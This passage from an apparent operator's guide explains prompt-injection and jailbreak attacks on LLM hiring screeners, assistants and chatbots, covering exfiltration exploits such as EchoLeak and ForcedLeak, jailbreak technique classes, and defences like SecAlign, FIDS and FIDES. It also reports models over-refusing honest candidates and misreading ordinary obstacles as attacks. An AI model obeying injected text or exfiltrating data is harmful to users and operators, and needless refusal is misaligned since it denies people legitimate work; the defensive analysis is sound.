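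The method uses direct preference optimisation, a common way to train a model on pairs of better and worse answers. For an input *x*, a good answer *g* and a bad answer *b*, training reduces the loss

*L* = −log σ( β log [π(*g*|*x*) / π₀(*g*|*x*)] − β log [π(*b*|*x*) / π₀(*b*|*x*)] ).

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability that the original model gave it. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to changes from the original model. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the recipe and halves that of the yoga answer, the loss falls to about 0.22 when β is 1. The loss falls further as the gap between the two answers widens, but the probability of the bad answer never reaches exactly zero.

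Chen and colleagues found that *SecAlign* inadvertently taught models to ignore whatever instruction came last, because its training examples always put the injected instruction at the end of the data. In ordinary use, the last instruction is often the user's real request. When a user asked one such model to read a file and adjust a rent payment, it returned nothing.

Their version, Meta SecAlign, puts about half of the stray instructions at the beginning. The table shows the effect on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. AgentDojo tests models that use software tools, and WASP tests models that browse the web. SEP is Zverev and colleagues' test of stray instructions, described earlier.

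| Measure | Before training | Stray instructions always last | Stray instructions at either end |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: ordinary tasks completed | 59.8% | 15.5% | 84.5% |
| AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| WASP: ordinary tasks completed | 62.2% | 48.6% | 59.5% |
| SEP: attacks that succeeded | 99.7% | 4.0% | 4.0% |

The model in the middle column has the best result against AgentDojo attacks, but it is hard to hijack because it does very little, completing only 15.5 percent of its tasks. A buyer who sees a low attack success rate should therefore also ask for the model's score on ordinary work.

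The source of the sample answers also mattered. Chen and colleagues had the original model write both the good and the bad answers, and the trained model followed 4.0 percent of the stray instructions in SEP. When they used answers from the stronger GPT-5 instead, it followed 36.2 percent. They think training on another model's answers leads the model to learn that model's style at the expense of learning to resist injections.

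An operator can download the trained Meta SecAlign models and run them with no extra delay per request. The protection works only if the operator's software puts each piece of text in the right kind of message. Chen and colleagues assume that it does, and that the user is honest. If a résumé were pasted into the same message as the recruiter's request, the model would give it the same authority as the request. Roy and colleagues put the request, job description and résumé in the user's message, so their results show what warnings and marks can do without this separation.

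### A rule against cheating and its cost to honest applicants

Mu and colleagues tested a much blunter instruction on their résumé screener, which told the model to reject any candidate who was trying to cheat the system. They also developed a training method called Foreign Instruction Detection through Separation (FIDS). They took 10,000 examples from a general collection of conversations, none of them from hiring, and inserted an unrelated instruction into each one. They then trained a model to point out the inserted instruction and refuse to follow it.

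According to their abstract, the rule reduced attacks by 10.1 percentage points and raised false rejections by 12.5 points, while FIDS reduced attacks by 15.4 points and raised false rejections by 10.4 points. The attack success rates below average their reported results for the four places where they inserted the text.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Honest candidates accepted |
|---|---|---|
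| None | 42.2% | 46.2% |
| Anti-cheating rule | 32.1% | 33.7% |
| FIDS | 26.8% | 35.9% |
| Both | 16.0% | 26.8% |

The rule stopped about a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. It also cut the share of honest candidates accepted from 46.2 to 33.7 percent, a drop of more than a quarter. Using both defences stopped about three-fifths of those attacks but cut acceptances of honest candidates by about two-fifths.

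The harm to honest applicants looks worse once we account for how rare manipulation is. If 100 of 10,000 applicants had manipulated their résumés, then at these rates the rule would prevent about 10 successful manipulations and turn away about 1,240 honest applicants whom the model would otherwise have accepted. That is more than 120 honest applicants for each manipulation stopped. For FIDS, the ratio is about 67 to one.

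These figures probably come from a single small model, Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, because the 46.2 percent acceptance rate matches the one Mu and colleagues report for it elsewhere. The rule stopped more attacks on larger models. The average attack success rate fell from 39 to 12 percent on GPT-4o Mini, and from 95 to 32 percent on GPT-5 Mini with minimal reasoning. It is unknown whether the larger models also rejected fewer honest applicants.

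The rule's effect also depended on the kind of attack. In the main defence test, it halved the success rate of invented experience, from 41 to 21 percent, but did almost nothing against false claims that the job's requirements had changed, which still succeeded 81 percent of the time. The model may not have classified these claims as cheating by the candidate, since they looked like notices from the employer. FIDS reduced their success rate to 55 percent, perhaps because it had learned to detect text that didn't belong, whoever seemed to have written it.

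A rule about cheating harms honest applicants because the model has to judge their intentions from text alone. The rule doesn't define cheating, so the model may apply it to a long list of skills, a confident opening paragraph or a career that fits the job unusually well, and good candidates often have all three. The model also can't see whether a phrase was hidden or ask the applicant about it. Mentioning cheats in the prompt may make the model stricter with everyone, which would explain why it rejected so many honest candidates.

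That strictness may also explain some of the apparent protection. If the researchers compared the label after an attack with one from before they added the rule, a model that rates everyone lower would appear to resist attacks without detecting any.

Even when the model correctly detects a command in a résumé, a penalty may fall on the wrong person, since the text may have come from a template or an agency. It is safer for the operator to instruct the model to ignore any commands in the résumé and assess the rest as usual. If the operator wants to know about suspected commands, the model can report them in a separate field that doesn't affect the score.

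FIDS also has a practical problem. In Mu and colleagues' example, the model points out the stray instruction and asks the user what to do instead of finishing the task. That is sensible in a chat, but when software scores thousands of résumés overnight, nobody is there to answer, so the operator has to decide what happens to an applicant with no score.

### What current system cards report

Most operators use a commercial model and rely on its provider's training. Providers publish some test results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79 percent of indirect injections, up from 96.23 percent for its predecessor. The new model also resisted 99.99 percent of attempts by users to override the operator's instructions.

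OpenAI trained Astra against GPT-Red, an automated attacker model that it trained to find weaknesses in other models (*GPT-Red*, 2026). It also used GPT-Red for the tests behind these scores. The scores show that the training worked against this kind of attacker, but they are weaker evidence about people who attack in other ways.

Astra did less well in a test by the security company Gray Swan, which used 1,810 selected attacks that tried to make the model steal or destroy data, compromise a system or make unauthorised payments. OpenAI reports an estimated 8.5 percent chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed against Astra, compared with 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

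Cheaper models in the same family are worse at resisting prompt injection. 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* gives the results from OpenAI's system card *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (7 October 2026). Sol resisted 97.13 percent of indirect injections, and Luna, which runs the free version of ChatGPT, resisted 95.80 percent. If the tests were the same, an attack was about 20 times as likely to succeed against Luna as against Astra. An operator that picks a small model to score résumés cheaply can't rely on the figures for the largest one. OpenAI has since published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), so all of these results describe the previous release.

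Anthropic reports lower attack success on similar tests. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a Gray Swan test with 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 2.0 percent of the time, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. Anthropic says the later Mythos 5.1 is its most robust model yet on an outside test of indirect injection. The 2.0 percent may not be comparable with OpenAI's 8.5 percent, because Gray Swan's attacks and the protections around each model may have differed.

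Those protections can matter more than the model. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that attacks on Opus 4.8 in a browser succeeded 31.5 percent of the time without safeguards and 0.5 percent with them. An operator that uses the model through its API may not get the safeguards in Anthropic's own browser product, so it needs to ask which figure applies to the service it is buying.

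None of these tests measures whether an attack can make a model give a candidate a better score. They mostly involve actions that a well-trained model should avoid anyway, such as stealing data. Giving a candidate a higher label looks harmless by comparison, and even the full GPT-5, a leading model at the time, did so in most of Mu and colleagues' attacks when it used minimal reasoning. Newer models may well do better, but a system card can't confirm that for résumés.

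Training can also make a model too suspicious. 鲍 reports that OpenAI found its newer models sometimes mistook an ordinary obstacle in a test for a prompt injection. A screener that made the same mistake might ignore a real qualification because of how the applicant phrased it.

### Why the boundary can still fail

Warnings, delimiters, marks and message types are only tokens in the model's input, and training can only make the model likely to treat them as a boundary. An applicant could write in the style of an employer's policy notice, which may work because, as Ye and colleagues found, models rely more on how text sounds than on its label. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

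The operator's software can also label untrusted text as trusted, for example when a candidate's email is pasted into a recruiter's note. The model may then follow a command in the email because the text is labeled as trusted.

In hiring, it isn't always clear where the boundary should be. An honest applicant might write in a cover letter that five years of running a family business should count as management experience. That sentence is evidence about the applicant, but it also asks the reader to interpret a requirement generously. Roy and colleagues tested one type of attack that makes almost the same request, telling the model to accept related experience in place of a mandatory qualification. A recruiter would consider the applicant's argument and might accept it. A model that ignored every such sentence would be harder to manipulate, but it would also ignore some legitimate arguments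 that people write cover letters to make.

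## Limiting what the feature can reach and do

Document checks, warnings and special training all let some injections through, so an operator also has to limit the damage they can do. Microsoft advises companies to assume that indirect injection is inevitable and to design systems that contain it. It distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails whatever the model does. An injection classifier is probabilistic, while leaving out the function that sends email is deterministic because no injected instruction can then make the feature send any.

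### The dangerous combination

An injection can do the most harm when a feature reads untrusted text, has access to private data, and can send data out or take actions. Willison calls the combination that allows data theft the "lethal trifecta". Suppose a recruiter's AI assistant reads applications, searches the notes on every candidate and sends email. A command in one résumé could make it look up the other finalists' salary expectations and email them to the applicant. Removing any one of the three abilities would prevent that theft.

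| What the operator removes | What an injection can no longer do | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted text | Reach the model | Ordinary mistakes, but the assistant can't read applications |
| Private data | Steal other candidates' details | Unwanted messages and misleading answers |
| Ways to send data or act | Deliver data to the attacker or change a record | Misleading answers to the recruiter |

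A hiring platform can't remove the untrusted text, because the feature has to read applications. It can split the assistant into two parts, one that reads applications but can't search or send email, and one that sends email but never receives what applicants wrote. The split fails if the second part reads a summary written by the first, since a command in an application can survive in the summary.

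A feature that cannot send email can still leak data. When software opens a web page or loads a picture, it sends a request to another computer, and the address in that request can contain data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature that worked when a user had connected it to Gmail. An email from a stranger could make the feature take data from the inbox and send it out while browsing. The researchers who found the attack reported that it succeeded in all their repeated tests. The request came from the service's own servers, so an employer monitoring its staff's computers might not have detected it.

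### Three leaks and the fixes

Slack AI answers questions by searching a company's messages. It could read public channels, the private channels open to the user, and uploaded documents, according to Willison (2024) in *20th August 2024*. The security company PromptArmor found that text planted by an attacker could make Slack AI show the user a link that sent private data to the attacker when clicked. Slack AI had begun reading most uploaded files only on 14 August 2024, according to ITPro's *Hackers could dupe Slack's AI features to expose private channel messages*. PromptArmor argued that an attacker might no longer need a Slack account, because an employee could upload the attacker's file.

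Slack (2024) confirmed a narrower problem, in which someone with an account in the same workspace could phish other users for certain data. It released a patch on 20 August, the day the research appeared, and had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. Its notice doesn't explain what the patch changed, so other operators can't learn much from the fix.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works across a company's email, documents and chats, could read an employee's email and every file the employee could open. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attack of the same name that could have let an outsider steal that data by sending one email. The data could leave when the employee later asked Copilot a question, even if they clicked nothing. Researchers at Aim Security got past Copilot's existing injection classifier, its filter for outside links, and its restrictions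 on which sites could load content in its window.

Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May. The public record followed on 11 June. The copy kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists the severity as 9.3 out of 10, while the American vulnerability database rated it 7.5. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw and that customers did not need to take any action.

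Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips some links and embedded images from incoming outside content, and that customers can keep external messages out of Copilot's input in certain situations. Excluding those messages removes untrusted text from the dangerous combination, but Copilot's answers may then miss something relevant in a client's email.

The ForcedLeak vulnerability in Salesforce's Agentforce is closer to the job application case because the untrusted text came through a public web form. Agentforce is a platform for building AI agents that work with a company's customer records. Many companies that use Salesforce put a form on their website where potential buyers leave their details, and an employee may later ask an agent to process the entry. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports that text in the form could have exposed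 data including customers' contact details, information about pending sales and internal communications.

Salesforce had restricted the sites that could receive data, but one domain on its approved list had expired. Anyone could have bought it for as little as $5 (The Hacker News, 2025). Noma Security told Salesforce about the flaw on 28 July 2025. Salesforce took back control of the domain and, from 8 September, stopped its agents from sending output to any address not on a customer's trusted list. It described the list as protection "after a successful prompt injection", so the fix doesn't depend on the model resisting an injection.

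Salesforce also began requiring a person to confirm certain standard Agentforce actions before they run. Its *Security Advisories* for August 2025 list resetting a password, cancelling an order and updating a customer's contact details among the actions affected. They give prompt injection as the reason for the change but don't mention ForcedLeak.

Security researchers found all three flaws, which shows that theft was possible but not that criminals were doing it. Similar flaws have continued to appear. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), a notice dated 4 June, confirms another critical flaw in Copilot. Microsoft had fully fixed it and had not seen anyone exploit it. This one, named SearchLeak, required the victim to click a link. It could have exposed emails, passwords, calendar entries and stored documents, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft Fixes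 Critical Copilot SearchLeak Vulnerability That Could Expose Emails and Files*.

In August 2026 Atlassian fixed a flaw in its Rovo assistant that let a single crafted link expose company data (Mascellino, 2026, *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*). Microsoft patched a set of Copilot flaws called CoSnitch the same month, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. On 5 December Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, reported three more ways to attack Copilot, together called ReLeak. Microsoft has repeatedly patched Copilot, but an assistant that can search everything an employee can open can still expose a lot of data when someone finds a new flaw.

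### Fewer permissions, closed exits and human approval

Least privilege means giving each part of a system only the access its task requires. Mintz advises employers to apply this principle to AI tools. Assistants often break it by inheriting all the permissions of the person using them. Microsoft lets customers label sensitive files and stop Copilot from summarising them, but this protects only the files that someone has labelled.

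A hiring platform can instead limit the model's access to what each task needs. When a recruiter asks for a summary of one application, the software can load only that application and the job description. If the model has no search function, a command to look up other candidates can't work. The restriction has to be in the database or the application, because a model can fail to follow an instruction in the prompt not to search.

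Operators can also block the routes by which data leaves. After the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that Copilot could leak data through images, Microsoft blocked that route and then similar ones, including certain untrusted links. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* describes a stricter default, in which the assistant removes any web address that an administrator has not listed as trusted.

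Such lists take work to maintain. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* warned administrators that they had to add every outside domain their agents needed or risk disrupting the service. A hurried administrator may approve too many domains, and an approved domain can expire, as one on Salesforce's list did. Operators should therefore give each entry an owner and an expiry date.

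An overlooked route can also defeat the other restrictions. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode limits how data can leave a conversation. A flaw in how ChatGPT previewed web code let crafted content get around those limits and take chat data, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026). OpenAI has since patched the flaw.

If a feature has to send messages or make payments, software can check the recipient. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) places a gateway between an agent and its tools. The gateway allows an email or payment only if the user's request names the recipient or the recipient is in the organisation's directory, so it doesn't have to recognise an injection. If it refuses a call, the agent receives the reason and may try something else. A hiring platform could send interview invitations only to the address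 in the candidate's account. That would stop invitations from going to strangers, but an injection could still get an unqualified candidate invited.

The operator can ask a person to approve actions that no fixed rule can judge. For example, Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, but the user has to approve the text and send it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) warn in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* that frequent requests lead to confirmation fatigue, in which people approve requests without reading them. Operators should therefore require approval only for actions that matter and are fairly rare. The approval screen should show the real recipient and the full message, taken directly from the pending action, because injected text may have altered any description the model writes.

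### Separating the model that plans from the model that reads

Some features need private data, outside text and tools at the same time. An assistant that reads email and arranges meetings can't give up any of them. Its designers can still keep outside text away from the model that chooses the actions. Willison proposed this "Dual LLM" pattern in 2023. Costa and colleagues illustrate it with a request to summarise three emails and send the summary to someone:

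1. The planning model sees the user's request and asks the software to fetch the emails.
2. The software stores them and tells the planning model only the name of the place where they are, such as "emails_0".
3. The planning model asks a second model, which has no tools, to summarise the contents of "emails_0".
4. The software stores the summary under another name, and the planning model tells the software to send it to the person the user named.

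A command in one of the emails may spoil the summary, but it can't change the recipient, because the planning model never reads it.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) identifies CaMeL and FIDES as systems that use this pattern. In CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, the planning model turns the user's request into a short program before it sees any outside text. A special interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks the operator's policies before each tool call.

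FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, hides a piece of data from the planning model only when showing it would make the model's input less trustworthy. It relies on information-flow control, a method from computer security that attaches labels to data and carries them along as the data moves. One label records whether the data is trusted, and another records who may read it. When the software combines two pieces of data, *x* and *y*, the result is untrusted if either piece is, and its permitted readers are

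readers(*x* + *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*).

Suppose the recruiter and the hiring manager may read the interview notes, while the recruiter and the payroll office may read the salary file. Only the recruiter may then read a summary based on both. Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the data's labels against the operator's policies. One policy allows a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced it. Another lets the agent send data only if every recipient may read it. These checks stop the agent from sending protected data directly, although someone who can watch its actions may still infer a little about that data.

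An assistant sometimes has to act on what an email contains, for example by creating a calendar entry if someone has asked for a meeting. FIDES handles this by restricting the second model's output to fixed fields. In this example, the second model reads the email and can answer only yes or no, so the planning model receives at most one bit from the untrusted text. A choice among *k* options carries at most log₂ *k* bits, but free text has no such limit and could contain a new command. An operator can therefore let the planning model act on a yes or no from an untrusted email, but not on free text.

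### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, using 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals in four simulated settings. The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents using GPT-4o completed when not under attack. The averages give each setting equal weight. The last column shows the number of successful attacks in a separate test, excluding cases the researchers thought the benchmark had misjudged.

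| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, without policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 | 152 |
| Ordinary, with policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 | 0 |
| FIDES, without policy checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 60.6 | 21 |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 | 0 |

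With policy checks, FIDES stopped every attack but completed 34 percentage points fewer tasks than the unprotected agent. FIDES lost about 24 of those points even before the checks applied. GPT-4o often confused the names of stored data or made unnecessary calls that brought untrusted text into its input. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, the share of travel tasks completed under the checks rose from 41 to 68 percent. Both models are now old, so an operator using a newer one would probably lose fewer tasks.

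A better model can't recover all of the lost tasks. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is meant to prevent. In the travel setting, the ordinary agent lost nothing because the policy allowed most of the tools it needed, as long as no private data reached the wrong person. The loss therefore depends heavily on what the feature does, and an operator has to measure it on its own tasks.

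*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports a larger loss. Agents completed 83.7 percent of tasks with only AgentDojo's built-in defence, but 33.2 percent when software also enforced the FIDES policy. The study appears to have used the policy without FIDES's way of hiding data, which would explain why the result is closer to that of the ordinary agent with checks. With a different policy, based on where each piece of data came from, agents completed 62.5 percent of tasks.

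An operator also has to work out what each task should allow and write a policy for it, and an injection can still use anything the policy permits by mistake. In *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026), no attack succeeded against an agent restricted to a fixed workflow, even when the attackers adapted their text over many attempts, but the researchers had supplied an ideal policy for each task.

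### A résumé screener with no tools

A résumé screener loses much less from these restrictions than an email assistant does, because it only has to report what a résumé contains and doesn't need to send or look up anything. Roy and colleagues describe a design in which the model assesses each requirement separately and an automated rule makes the selection. In their tests, the model could mark the evidence for each requirement as present, absent or unclear.

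One of their example jobs, for a software engineer, requires backend experience and three skills: REST APIs (a common way for programs to exchange data), SQL and automated testing. A restricted screener for this job could work as follows:

1. The software gives the model the cleaned résumé and the four requirements, with no information about other candidates.
2. The model returns one of the three labels for each requirement, and the software refuses any other output.
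3. Ordinary code applies the employer's rule. It might shortlist candidates with four "present" labels and send any résumé with an "unclear" label to a recruiter.
4. A separate part of the platform, which never reads résumés, sends an invitation after a recruiter approves it.

The model can give only 3⁴ = 81 different answers, or about 6.3 bits of information. An injection can't reveal a recruiter's notes, because the model doesn't have them. It can't put a phishing message on the recruiter's screen, because the output has no room for one. The applicant can't delete a requirement by falsely claiming that the employer has dropped it, because the code keeps the list. That kind of claim was among the strongest attacks in Mu and colleagues' tests, and it could still lead the model to mark the requirement as present.

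Assessing one résumé at a time also prevents one applicant's text from directly affecting another's result, and it avoids errors caused by the order of the résumés, which can occur without any attack. When Roy and colleagues asked four models to choose between two résumés, all four picked the stronger one much more often when it came second.

It helps to apply the rule in code because models may not apply it themselves. For the software job, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when the researchers removed three required qualifications from the résumé. But the model still shortlisted that résumé every time they asked it for a yes-or-no decision. Code that received three "absent" labels would have kept the candidate off the shortlist.

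But the code depends on the labels being right. When Roy and colleagues removed required qualifications, models detected between 26 percent (MiniMax-M3) and 87 percent (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) of the removals. An operator should run this test before choosing a model, because a fixed format doesn't make the assessments more accurate.

Recruiters will also want to know why the model marked a requirement as present. Injected text could mislead them through a written explanation, so the model could return the line numbers of the evidence instead. The software would then show those lines from the résumé, and the recruiter could see whether they describe work with SQL or contain a command.

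### Why the score can still be wrong

The software has to allow the answer that marks all four requirements as present, just as it has to allow a "strong match", and a dishonest applicant needs nothing more. An attacker who controls a single yes or no in the calendar example might create an unwanted meeting, but in hiring that one answer can decide who gets an interview.

Information-flow control has the same limit. A résumé is untrusted, so any assessment based on it is untrusted too. A strict policy would stop the software from using that assessment for a shortlist, which would make the screener useless. The operator has to make an exception, and the labels then provide no protection against a manipulated assessment. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that injected text can still corrupt what the second model writes, for example by making it return an empty summary. They don't count an attack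 as successful if it only changes text without redirecting the agent or leaking data, so FIDES could be credited with stopping every attack on a hiring platform even if every résumé score had been manipulated.

Roy and colleagues' results suggest that putting the selection rule in code would stop some manipulation. They examined 2,191 attempts to reverse the model's decision, made either by a recruiter or through a résumé. The decision changed in 93 of them, and each time the model's justification contained a new error or contradiction. In some of these cases, the model changed its decision but still reported the résumé evidence as before. Code that used only the reported evidence would have ignored the changed decision. In others, the model also changed a requirement from "not met" to "met", and the code would have accepted the false assessment.

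An operator can reduce this risk by taking some judgements away from the model. If a job requires a nursing licence, the model can extract the licence number and ordinary code can look it up in the official register, which the applicant can't edit. For a skill such as SQL, the employer can set a short test. Most other claims in a résumé, such as having led a team or improved a process, have no register or quick test, so the screener's assessment still depends on what the applicant wrote.

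## Keeping a customer-facing chatbot within its job

An operator can restrict a résumé screener's output to a few fixed labels, but a public chatbot has to write sentences in reply to whatever people type. Its users, unlike most applicants, can also try different attacks as often as they like and see every answer.

Employers use these chatbots too. The restaurant chain Chipotle has one called Ava Cado, which collects candidates' details, answers their questions about the company, books meetings and sends job offers (Fortune, 2024). Chipotle's chief operating officer credits it with cutting the time to hire someone from 12 days to 4 (Fore, 2026, *Chipotle COO calls hiring one of the ‘most painful processes’*).

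A chatbot like this can fail in three ways:

- It produces something the model provider forbids, such as instructions for making a weapon.
- It does harmless work outside the operator's purpose, such as writing software for a stranger at the operator's expense.
- It makes a statement or promise that the operator never authorised, such as telling a candidate that they have the job.

The provider's safety training mainly addresses forbidden output, because the provider doesn't know an employer's hiring policy and writing software is a legitimate use of the same model elsewhere.

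### How people get a chatbot past its rules

Most jailbreaks of chatbots belong to a few broad classes:

- Disguise makes a forbidden request look like part of the chatbot's normal work.
- Role-play asks for the forbidden content as part of a story or a character's speech.
- Splitting spreads a request over pieces that look harmless separately.
- Coded output makes the answer look harmless to a filter that reads only the answer.
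- Persistence repeats or gradually raises a request until the chatbot agrees.
- Automated search uses software to try many wordings, sometimes with access to the model's internals.

Users can sometimes get a chatbot to do something outside its job just by asking. In December 2023 Chris White, a musician and software engineer, noticed that the chat window on the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California car dealership, was "powered by ChatGPT". He asked it to write a short Python program, and it did. According to Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023), screenshots spread, other people joined in, and one of them got the chatbot to agree to sell a car for $1.

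Fullpath, the company that supplied the chatbot, shut it down on that dealer's site. Its chief executive, Aharon Horwitz, said that people had tried for hours and that most attempts failed. Business Insider confirmed from some of the logs that the chatbot often refused. But one screenshot of a successful attempt is enough for a news story, and if each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of success, 200 attempts have an 87 percent chance of producing at least one success.

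### Free work at the operator's expense

People were still using company chatbots as free general assistants in 2026. In March they found that Pepper, Chipotle's customer-service bot, would answer programming questions. CX Foundation's *Chipotle’s Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) reports that Chipotle soon blocked off-topic conversations, but that users could still lead Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, off topic. Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* describes how developers also connected Pepper to a programming tool, until Chipotle changed its software to prevent it.

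It is unclear how much this cost Chipotle. CX Foundation thinks the company risked spending significant sums on AI tokens, but Yafit Lev-Aritz, a law professor, told Gizmodo that the activity did not meaningfully affect the company's costs. Neither gives a figure.

Operators can't count on the law to deter this kind of use. The legal experts Gizmodo interviewed thought it unlikely that using a free public chatbot for an unintended purpose breaks the main American law against computer hacking, although publishing instructions for others increases the legal risk. Chipotle might have a claim under its terms of use, but Lev-Aritz said the damages would be hard to quantify.

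### Who answers for a chatbot's statements

In January 2024, a customer named Ashley Beauchamp got the delivery company DPD's chatbot to swear and to call DPD the worst delivery firm in the world. The failure was embarrassing, but nobody lost money by believing the chatbot. DPD blamed an error after a system update and immediately disabled the AI part of the chatbot, according to HCAMag's *AI chatbot calls DPD 'worst delivery firm in the world'*.

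A believable mistake can be more expensive, even without an attack. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Air Canada's policy did not allow applications after travel, and the airline refused the refund.

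In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

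The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation, which requires a customer to show that the company owed them a duty of care and carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that they lost money by reasonably relying on it. Someone who had talked a chatbot into selling a car for $1 would struggle to show reasonable reliance, whereas Moffatt had asked an ordinary question and received a plausible answer.

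Air Canada's chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. An operator therefore can't assume that linking to the real policy protects it from liability for a wrong answer. The decision doesn't settle whether contract terms could have protected the airline, because Air Canada didn't supply the relevant terms. Courts elsewhere don't have to follow the decision.

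The UK's Competition and Markets Authority tells businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that they are responsible for an AI agent as they would be for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover.

In 2026, Zack Giacomelli wanted to sell a BMW back to BMW Toronto, an independent dealership, and exchanged texts with "Quinn" without realising it was a chatbot. Quinn offered C$27,162.79, exactly what he still owed on the car loan. A salesperson then withdrew the offer and proposed C$20,000. According to the Miami Herald's *BMW Dealer Pays Up After AI Chatbot Makes Costly X3 Offer*, the chatbot had mistaken the loan balance for the buyback price. The dealership honoured the original offer after the broadcaster CBC contacted it.

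It is disputed whether the dealer had to pay. Edelstein (2026), in *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3*, reports that Giacomelli had replied with a slightly higher counteroffer. A lawyer consulted by CBC thought it was still reasonable to believe there was an agreement, because the chatbot had arranged a meeting to complete the deal. The UCDA, an association of used-car dealers in Ontario, argues in *Is an AI Chatbot an OMVIC Salesperson?* that a counteroffer rejects the original offer, so no contract existed. The association has an interest in that answer, but the point about counteroffers applies equally to human salespeople. The argument wouldn't help a dealer whose customer had accepted the chatbot's offer without changing it.

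### Telling the model to stay on topic

The simplest control is an instruction in the prompt that lists what the chatbot may discuss. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works with 20 models with publicly available weights in *OffTopicEval*. They wrote instructions for 21 chatbots with different jobs and gave each one 50 legitimate questions. They also asked 3,351 exam questions on unrelated subjects, first plainly and then reworded by another model to look like part of the chatbot's job. The table shows the results for five of the larger models.

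| Model | Legitimate questions accepted, English | Plain off-topic questions refused, English | Disguised off-topic questions refused, English | Legitimate questions accepted, Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% | 97.6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.3% | 80.4% | 35.8% | 98.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% | 98.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.7% | 94.2% | 18.2% | 71.1% |
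| Mistral 24B | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% | 49.0% |

The 12 models in Lei and colleagues' main comparison missed about 30 percent of plain off-topic questions in English and 74 percent of disguised ones. Lei and colleagues write that models missed 12 percent of the plain questions on average, which is too low for the whole group but matches the average for Qwen-3 235B, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B.

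Their overall score combines the share of legitimate questions accepted, *A*, with the average refusal rate for the two kinds of off-topic question, *R*:

score = 2*AR* / (*A* + *R*).

Mistral scores highest at 80.0, and Qwen-3 235B scores 77.8. Most operators would do better with Qwen, because out of 1,000 ordinary questions in English, Mistral would turn away about 270 and Qwen about 10. The score favours Mistral because half of *R* comes from disguised questions, which few real customers ask.

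Adding text to the prompt that directed the model back to the operator's instructions raised Llama 3.3 70B's result by 41 percent. Such text is easy to add, and newer models may also follow the operator's instructions better. But the model still determines what counts as on topic. Ian Jacobs, an analyst at Opus Research, told CX Foundation that companies should enforce a chatbot's scope in the product as well as in the prompt.

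### Fixed answers for prices and policies

An operator can go further and stop the model from writing the answers that matter most. Suppose a candidate asks a hiring chatbot whether the employer sponsors work visas:

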